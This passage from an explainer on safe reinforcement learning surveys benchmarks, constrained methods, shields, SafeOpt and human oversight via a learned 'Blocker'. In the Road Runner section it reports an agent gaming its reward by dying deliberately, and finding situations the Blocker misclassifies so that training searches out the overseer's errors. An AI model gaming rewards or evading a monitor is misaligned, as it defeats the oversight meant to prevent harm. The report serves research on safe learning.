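Two years later, Achiam helped run a broader test that reversed this result. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments that combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. The robots are a simple sliding one, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. The obstacles include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout of the obstacles changes at random with each rollout, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

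A rollout lasts 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 25 per rollout. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. Ray and colleagues measured the reward and cost per rollout, and also the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the total number of steps. They included the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step the agent takes while learning. However, wild swings in cost can produce the same rate as steady behavior.

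The table gives averages over all 18 environments. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that ignore cost. The researchers scaled each column so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
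| TRPO with Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but gave up two thirds or more of the reward, while CPO kept most of both. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, which apparently mattered more in these harder environments. They also left out the predictor of unsafe states used in the 2017 version, and they caution that they tuned all the algorithms by hand. Doggo, the hardest case, could walk well without constraints, but PPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned none of the reward that plain PPO earned.

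The limit itself was generous. An agent that met it on average throughout a 10-million-step run would still have made 250,000 unsafe steps.

### Finished policies in 2025 and 2026

Safety-Gymnasium and newer benchmarks have since replaced Safety Gym, though many still use the limit of 25. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on graphics processors, up to about 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium. The speed let the researchers train each method for 500 million steps and repeat most experiments ten times. They compared seven safe methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

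PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier produced final policies with an average cost below the limit of 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level. Plain PPO did so in three. The Lagrangian method was cautious, though, and earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two combinations. P3O, which increases its cost penalty while the agent is over the limit, earned the highest reward of any safe policy in eight, but it was safe in only 17. When the agents learned from camera images instead of direct sensor readings, they generally earned less reward and had more trouble staying under the limit, and no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

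Some older tasks remain difficult too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two new algorithms on CarButton, in which the wheeled robot presses buttons among hazards. After 3 million steps, one had an average cost of 58.8 against the limit of 25. The other had a cost of 4.0, but its average reward was slightly below zero.

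All these scores are averages over rollouts, which can hide a few very bad ones. If 36 rollouts have a cost of 10 each and four have a cost of 150 each, the average is 24 and the policy passes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 40 rollouts from one trained policy per task and singled out the worst four. In the navigation tasks, the highest-cost rollouts built up violations over long stretches rather than in a single unlucky bump.

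### Cost incurred during training

*SGPC* (2026) evaluates trained policies with 500 rollouts per method, under limits of 25, 15 and 5. Such tests can show whether the policies meet strict limits, but not how many accidents happened during training.

Tomilin and colleagues measured costs both during training and in the finished policies for four of their methods at the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four finished policies met the cost limit, but three of the methods had exceeded it during training. The exception, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. P3O learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, but it also had the largest violations on all but one of the tasks where any method exceeded the limit. On the humanoid task, where the limit was 25 per rollout, its excess averaged more than 25 per rollout over the whole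 of training.

On two other tasks, no method exceeded the limit at any point. Those tasks are a weak test of the safety methods, because even plain PPO ended up within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues also count only cost above the limit, so an agent with a steady cost of 24 would get a perfect score. Ray and colleagues' cost rate would include all of that cost.

Better control of the penalty weight reduces constraint violations. One variant of the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to how fast an error is changing as well as to its size. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, this variant had smaller violations than the ordinary version on every task where either version violated the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how long it takes to come back down, and reports smaller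 swings and faster recovery than Lagrangian methods.

The early part of training remains the most dangerous. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), the new method's cost peaks within the first 100,000 of a million steps and stays low afterwards on both tasks tested. Later training can also be unsafe. When a competing method was trained five times on a running task, its learned penalty weight fell to about zero in two of the runs, and the agent then broke the constraint at almost every step.

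### Learning about harm by causing it

The early peak occurs because an agent that learns about costs only from its own trials has to incur them first. In the two-action example, the penalty stays at zero until the agent has taken the risky action, whatever the step size. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard agents that neither model the world nor store past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". If the unsafe event is a trap, the agent may not be able to update again.

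Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit suits costs such as wear or battery use, but that no number of catastrophes is acceptable. For catastrophes, the natural limit seems to be zero. Since cost can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that unsafe events have probability zero. But a limit of zero causes problems for the usual algorithms. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, can never fall, because the agent can never be below the limit. Wagner and colleagues report that, in practice, Lagrangian methods tend to produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to finish the task.

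CPO has a different problem. If a room contains both a prize and a hazard, the quickest way to cut cost is to stop entering the room, so CPO does that and never learns to enter and walk around the hazard. SB-TRPO requires only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available at each update, which leaves the agent some freedom to learn the better route. If there are finitely many states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists, an idealized version provably approaches zero cost and the best reward compatible with it. This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes made during training, which Wagner and colleagues assume takes place in a simulator or other controlled setting. They put safe exploration outside the scope of their work.

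An agent needs some prior knowledge to stay safe during training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent already knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The agent follows this policy until it has enough data, and then considers only policies whose estimated cost plus a safety margin is within the limit. The margin shrinks as the agent gains experience. From these policies, it picks the one with the highest plausible reward. With a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, every policy the agent runs meets the limit, and its average shortfall in reward goes to zero. Learning is slower when the known policy's cost is only just below the limit, because the agent has little room to experiment.

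"Zero violation" here means only that no policy the agent uses has an expected cost above the limit, so unsafe events can still happen. In the two-action example, an agent that knows only that no action costs more than 1 can try the risky one 20% of the time from the first day without any violation. The proof also needs a limit above zero, because it requires a policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit, and costs can't be negative. It covers only problems with finitely many states and actions in which every rollout starts afresh.

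If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that total violation stays below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. In that total, safe rollouts can cancel unsafe ones. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes this cumulative violation from hard violation, which allows no cancelling. The distinction matters because a cautious policy does not help someone already injured under an earlier one. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the agent runs one policy with an expected cost of 0.4, then another with an expected cost of zero. The cumulative violation is zero, but the hard violation is 0.2.

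*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots with continuous movements. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the rollout to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that will follow if the agent takes the action and then reverts to the cautious policy. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the agent may go ahead when the estimate is 12, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 16.

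The agent tries its bolder actions in a model of the world that it learns from real rollouts. A simulated rollout ends wherever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then gets credit only for the reward that policy would be sure to earn. This encourages it to look for behavior that is safe and more rewarding.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the limit in every rollout of training. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions, with known bounds on how sharply it can change, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. In simulation, they found that SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. They also used it to train a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three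 tires. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the constraint throughout.

The race car could restart after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. Their limit also still applies to expected cost. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that such limits allow rare catastrophes in individual rollouts. It proposes instead a filter that blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions. Training with this filter produced no violations on Safety Gymnasium, though the theory assumes that the filter is perfect and the starting state is safe.

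## Shields that block unsafe actions

A filter that blocks unsafe actions has to check more than their immediate results, because an action can be harmless when the agent takes it and still make an accident unavoidable a few steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a filter, called a shield, from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the world. The shield works from the first step of training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses.

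Consider a vehicle on a straight road with d free cells between it and a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves that many cells. If it picks a new speed v and brakes as hard as it can from then on, it moves v cells, then v − 1, and so on down to 1 before it stops. It therefore needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 free cells, and the shield allows the new speed only if

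v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d

Suppose the vehicle is moving at speed 3, with six free cells ahead, and can choose speed 2, 3 or 4 for its next move. The shield allows speed 3, which needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, but blocks speed 4, which needs 10. Checking only the next step would have allowed speed 4, since moving four cells leaves two free. But the vehicle could then slow only to 3, and it would hit the wall.

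The rule also always leaves the vehicle at least one allowed action. If the vehicle has v(v + 1)/2 free cells and moves v cells, it has v(v − 1)/2 left, which is exactly what speed v − 1 requires.

### Computing a shield

Few problems have such a neat formula, so a program usually has to work out the safe states. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has four steps:

1. The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
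2. They build an abstraction, a model with finitely many states that shows what the world might do after each action. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every course of events that could really occur.
3. A program treats the rule and the model as a game between the agent and its environment. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
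4. The shield allows an action only if every result the model considers possible lies in the winning region.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program finds the winning region by working backward. It starts with the states that break the rule, then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into that set, and repeats this until there are none left to add. For the vehicle, speed 3 with one free cell is added on the first pass, because even braking to speed 2 would hit the wall. Speed 3 with two free cells is added on the second, because braking to 2 uses up both cells and leaves the vehicle still moving at speed 2 with no room. The remaining states are safe, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

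The main example in the 2017 paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, which in temporal logic is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

where G means "at every step" and ∧ means "and". To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield that results from these rules blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters. The designers did not write the number 93 anywhere. Nor did they have to model how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent was there to learn.

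Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterward. The real world may be less dangerous than that one, so a coarse model produces a stricter shield.

### A list of safe actions or a correction

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. With six free cells ahead, a shield that acts first gives the vehicle's agent a list of safe speeds, including 2 and 3, to pick from. A shield that acts afterward lets the agent pick any speed, but replaces 4 with a safe speed such as 3.

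Some common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. With these, the list is easy to use and leaves the final choice to the agent. A correcting shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But it complicates learning, because if the agent chooses speed 4 and the shield changes it to 3, the agent receives the reward for speed 3. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

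The 2017 paper also considers either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. If the rejected action gets the replacement's reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since it isn't penalized for them. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because without it the agent could take unsafe actions that it never learned to avoid.

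The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In one of the paper's gridworlds, where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and was not punished for proposing unsafe ones.

In a driving simulation, an agent with a shield never hit a wall, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agent also learned faster, as in the water-tank test. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface but made no difference to the score.

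### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent can block almost every action. Suppose each attempt to brake has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the vehicle's speed unchanged. A shield that excludes all risk would never let the vehicle start, because the brakes could fail every time.

A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of an accident below a limit ε over the next h steps. With six free cells, speed 3 requires three successful braking attempts in a row, so the risk is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Speed 2 leaves room for one failure, so its risk is about 0.01%. With ε at 1%, the shield would block speed 3 and allow speed 2.

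Permitting a little risk can help the agent learn. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Shields that permitted a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield or a shield that permitted no risk. When the shield permitted no risk, the drone took a long route around the buildings.

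But ε does not limit the risk of the whole run. At every step, the shield calculates an action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward. If the agent can take a 3% risk at every step and always has a safe way to continue, a shield with ε at 5% may allow the risk each time. If the agent takes it each time, the chance of an accident within 50 steps is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

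A short lookahead creates another gap. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the lookahead of a shield with a 5% risk limit. In their Crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In Gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows averages for the final policies over 100 training runs.

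| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On Crossroads, looking ahead 75 steps was no safer than looking ahead six. On Gravity, each increase in the number of steps made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

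### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual kind can both keep the risk over a whole run within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example amounts to a fair coin that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one. The permitted risk of death is 50%, so a policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies.

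Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the fatal door. The shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the door interferes with a policy that may be safe. But if the shield allows it, it must block the fatal door in the right room, which interferes with a different safe policy.

Heck and colleagues settle for a shield that can't become any more permissive without becoming unsafe, such as one that allows the fatal door on the left and never on the right. Their online version builds toward such a shield by blocking a risky choice the first time the agent requests it. After the run, it checks whether the worst policy it would allow with that choice permitted still meets the limit, and if so it permits the choice in later runs. It has to wait until the run ends because an immediate update would permit the fatal door in whichever room the agent entered,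 and an agent that always chose that door would always die.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that crashed in 24.0% of runs without a shield. With the limit at 20%, a shield that excluded all risk allowed 20.7% of the drone's choices. A shield that only compared risks step by step allowed all of them, so the crash rate stayed at 24.0%. The online shield allowed 53.8% and reduced the crash rate to 16.0%. On a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the step-by-step shield left the failure rate at 47.9%, the same as with no shield, while the online shield kept it to about 1%. All three shields need a complete and correct model, including every probability.

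Another way around the problem of the two rooms is to make the agent commit before the coin lands. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a risk budget, which is the probability of a violation it may still incur. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget. In the example, the agent starts with 50% and can assign 100% to the left room and nothing to the right, or the reverse. It can then follow either policy, but it cannot choose the fatal door in both rooms. Because the average budget never rises, the risk of the whole run stays within the original budget.

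### When the probabilities are unknown

An agent that needs to explore usually doesn't know the probabilities in its environment, so robust shielding estimates them from samples and allows for error. If an action caused a collision in 12 of 1,000 trials, the estimate is 1.2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The shield uses the values within such intervals that are worst for the agent. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit, both during learning and afterward. Designers can set the intervals so that they contain the true probabilities with a confidence of, say, 95%.

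Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this robust shield with one that used the plain estimates, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game. With few or moderately many samples, the plain estimates often led to policies that broke the safety limit. The policies trained with robust shields met the limit throughout. However, the researchers based each safety estimate on only 15 test runs, too few to rule out a modest failure rate, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

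With few samples, the intervals were wide and the agent earned less reward. On a slippery version of Pacman, the researchers could not build a shield from the smallest samples, because no policy met the limit under the worst-case values. The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Otherwise, no number of samples could prove that an unseen accident can't happen.

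The experiments drew up to 20,000 samples for every action in every state from a simulator. Collecting them in the real world would mean taking the dangerous actions thousands of times. A simulator avoids this but brings back the reality gap.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that needs neither a model nor a simulator. It also keeps a budget, but the budget limits expected cost, as in constrained reinforcement learning. While the agent learns, ProSh trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that is safest by the critic's estimates. In the earlier two-action example, where the cost limit is 0.2, if the agent proposed the risky action 60% of the time, the shield would replace it with the safe action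 two thirds of the time, bringing the expected cost down to the limit.

The ProSh paper proves an upper bound on expected cost that holds throughout training but depends on how accurate the critic is. The bound is weakest when the critic has been trained on little data, which is also when the agent most needs protection. The paper reports that ProSh stayed safe during training in experiments. The proof that the shield allows the best policy applies only to environments without randomness.

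*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), uses a learned critic to estimate the safety of whole sequences of actions. Accelerating toward a green light may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. In their simulated city, the agent therefore chooses among four options, each of which drives in one direction to the next intersection. Written rules give the probability that each step is safe, and the critic learns from these the probability that the whole option is safe.

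The shield then multiplies the agent's preference for each option by that probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the agent rates two options equally and their chances of being safe are 90% and 10%, it will choose the dangerous one 10% of the time. This lowers risk but doesn't cap it, because the agent will still take one of the options even if all of them are dangerous.

On the larger of two maps, the agent had to detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. It committed almost no violations when its critic was trained beforehand. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. Training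 the critic beforehand also requires a separate round of data collection.

### When the shield blocks exploration

If a shield learns from the agent's experience, blocking an action cuts off the data that could show the action is safe. The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues have this problem. They start with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, the program counts the outcomes, turns the counts into probability intervals, and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 rollouts.

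Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A cautious shield blocks the action because its risk could exceed the limit. The agent then never takes the action, so the interval never narrows, and the shield keeps blocking the action even if its true risk is 10%. The shield therefore treats an action that hasn't been tried enough the same way as one known to be dangerous.

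A shield's caution can make the agent less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data about it. The shield then rated this route safer than unfamiliar ones and kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might have existed.

An optimistic shield would use the 10% figure and allow the action. Brorholt and colleagues keep the cautious shield on most steps, but on 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all its actions, including those the shield would block. In two of the five environments, agents without this freedom missed better routes. But the random steps are unprotected, and a run of 100 steps contains about five of them, so the agent beside the sheer drop would again sometimes walk over the edge. The method therefore suits settings where a violation during training is serious but tolerable.

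The agent also earned less reward because it didn't know the probabilities. On Gravity, with the default lookahead of 100 steps, its final policy earned about 8, and about 4% of its runs were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, an agent earned about 20, and 4.5% of its runs were unsafe. The unshielded agent earned about 30, but 99.2% of its runs were unsafe.

### Wrong models, missing hazards and large state spaces

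Even a shield that has been proven safe protects the agent only when the environment matches the shield's model. Suppose an icy road lets the vehicle slow down only on every second step. Stopping from a new speed of 3 then takes 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 cells. A shield computed for a dry road would still allow speed 3 with six free cells ahead, and the vehicle would hit the wall.

This problem appears formally in the original construction, where Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won if the environment does something the model rules out, because no strategy can be expected to handle behavior outside the model. From then on, the resulting shield allows every action. In practice, engineers would want an alarm or a safe stop instead.

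The designers could build the shield for ice from the outset. With six free cells, it would allow a speed of at most 2, so the vehicle would also drive more slowly on dry roads, which is the usual drawback of a more cautious model.

Like a cost function, a shield covers only the hazards that its designers included. If d counts the cells up to the wall and a child runs into the road, the shield will allow a speed at which the agent hits the child. The same happens if the rule mentions children but the camera fails to recognize one. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of any state marked as a collision, but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The Seaquest test avoided this problem because the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's memory, while the agent learned from images of the screen.

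Adding hazards to the model multiplies the number of states. A model with 100 distances and 10 speeds has 1,000 states. If it also tracks a second vehicle in the same detail, it has a million, and with a third it has a billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Designers can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the vehicle's destination, but they have to judge correctly which details those are.

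Another remedy is to compute the shield during operation, and only for the next few steps. Heck and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid working through every state and action in advance. It saves a lot of computation, but the shield can miss dangers beyond its lookahead, as the 75-step shield did on Crossroads.

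## When the dangerous actions are not known in advance

The shields described so far require someone to specify which states are dangerous, and sometimes nobody can. For example, a doctor who has implanted electrodes along the spine of a patient with a spinal cord injury can choose among many patterns of stimulation to aid recovery. Some patterns would hurt, and nobody knows which until the patient has felt them. The doctor can still proceed safely by starting from a pattern the patient tolerates and changing it a little at a time. In other settings, a person may recognize a danger on sight but be unable to describe it beforehand. Researchers have based methods for safe exploration on both careful measurement and human judgment.

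### Extending a safe region by measurement

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems like spinal stimulation. SafeOpt searches for the best setting without trying any whose value is below a safety threshold. It needs at least one setting already known to be safe, and a limit on how fast the value can change between neighboring settings.

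If measurements were exact, the safety check would be simple arithmetic. Once the algorithm has measured the value f(x′) at a setting x′, it can treat another setting x as safe if

f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h

where d(x′, x) is the distance between the two settings, L is the steepest possible slope and h is the threshold. Let the value at x = 0 be 5, the threshold 0 and the steepest slope 2. At worst, the value drops by 2 for each unit of distance, so it can't fall below zero before x = 2.5, and the algorithm may test anything up to that point. If it tests 2.5 and gets a reading of 3, the value must stay at or above zero for at least another 1.5 units. The safe region now extends to 4. A reading of 0 would have ended the expansion in that direction.

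Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones. The range is narrow near tested settings and wider farther away. SafeOpt applies the safety check to the bottom of the range. If the true value at 2.5 probably lies between 2 and 4, the safe region extends only to 3.5 until more tests narrow the range.

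In each round, SafeOpt identifies the safe settings that might be the best and those near the edge that might enlarge the safe region if tested. It then tests the setting from either group with the widest range of plausible values.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and the algorithm eventually gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall. If the value dips below zero between x = 6 and x = 7, SafeOpt will never find an excellent setting at x = 10, and neither will any other safe algorithm that has only this information. The proof also assumes that one test doesn't affect the results of later ones, which would be false if a stimulation pattern left the patient more sensitive to the next.

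*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) reports using SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, starting from settings known to be safe. The researchers counted a setting as safe if the controller's performance score stayed above a minimum, so the method protected the aircraft only from failures that would lower that score.

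### If the assumed slope is wrong

In the example, if the value can actually change by 4 per unit, the reading of 5 at x = 0 guarantees safety only up to x = 1.25. A test at x = 2.5 could then find a value of −5, and the harm would be the first sign of the error. Later readings may also fail to reveal the error. Readings of 5 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 2.5 are consistent with a slope of 2, even if there is a narrow pit at x = 1.2, a point the algorithm already treats as safe.

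Overestimating the slope is safer but slower. If the designers set L to 10, they can treat only actions within half a unit of the first reading as safe. They have to choose L before they know the function, but a safe choice requires knowing how the function behaves where nobody has tested it.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls this number an additional "critical hyperparameter" and instead uses the Gaussian process directly to judge safety. Sui and colleagues mention that SafeOpt can also do this. But a Gaussian process also assumes how smoothly the value varies, and if the real function is rougher, the ranges will be too narrow.

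SafeOpt's proof also calls for extremely wide ranges. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how complicated the function can be, γ measures how much information t tests can yield, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Even with a negligible B, a γ of only 1 and a δ of 5%, the ranges extend more than 200 standard deviations each way by the tenth test. Using two or three standard deviations instead makes the algorithm far more practical, but the theorem no longer applies.

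### Learning how to recover

SafeOpt chooses one setting for each trial, but a moving robot has to choose an action at every moment, and each action affects what it can do next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn how such a system moves. The designers don't need a full model, but they must supply a simple backup controller and a home region where that controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a cart balancing a pole, the home region might be the states where the pole is nearly upright and the cart is moving slowly.

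Before each action, the program does the following:

1. It predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps.
2. It draws a region of uncertainty around each predicted state.
3. It allows the action if none of these regions touches a dangerous state and the last one lies entirely inside the home region.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

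With a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%. As in SOOPER, the agent does its bolder experiments inside the learned model.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test. On one navigation task, it earned an average of 22.9 points, while PPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned 34.2 but broke the safety rule every time. But the proof assumes that the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate. Early in training they weren't, and the agent committed some violations before the models had enough data.

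The method also depends heavily on the backup controller. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot collected all 1,000 points available for staying upright but none for moving forward.

### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

These methods need a quantity to measure that varies smoothly. A person watching an agent doesn't. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human oversight on agents learning three Atari video games. Losing a game has no real consequences, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

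For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over from the person and oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

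With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder, partly because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger because the scene looked so different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

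The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an agent with no oversight, but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The agent kept trying new behavior, and whenever fatal behavior got past the Blocker and led to a higher score, reinforcement learning made that behavior more common. Training therefore worked as a search for the Blocker's mistakes, which made them more serious than random errors would have been. Testing the Blocker on the person's recorded decisions could not have measured how well it would hold up against this search.

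In the two successful games, the person only had to react at the last moment, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a single late correction could prevent. A person overseeing the vehicle that approaches a wall would have to step in while it was still several cells away, before anything looked wrong.

### Why the Blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the Blocker and relying on penalties. After the period of human oversight, the agent lost many points for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but the rate never seemed to approach zero.

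In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because of forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stops getting examples of what happens there, and later updates to its neural network can undo what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action, it attempted no catastrophes. With learning on, the same kind of agent attempted about 0.08 per game.

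### How much human time it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of training a Blocker with a simple formula:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophic example × catastrophic examples needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per decision, one decision in 166 concerned a catastrophic action, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such actions. At those rates, collecting the examples takes about 4.4 hours.

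Oversight takes more human time as the agent gets safer. Once the Pong agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one decision in 100,000 involved a catastrophic action. If an agent behaved this well from the start, collecting 120 examples of such actions would take about 110 days. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a person at least a year.

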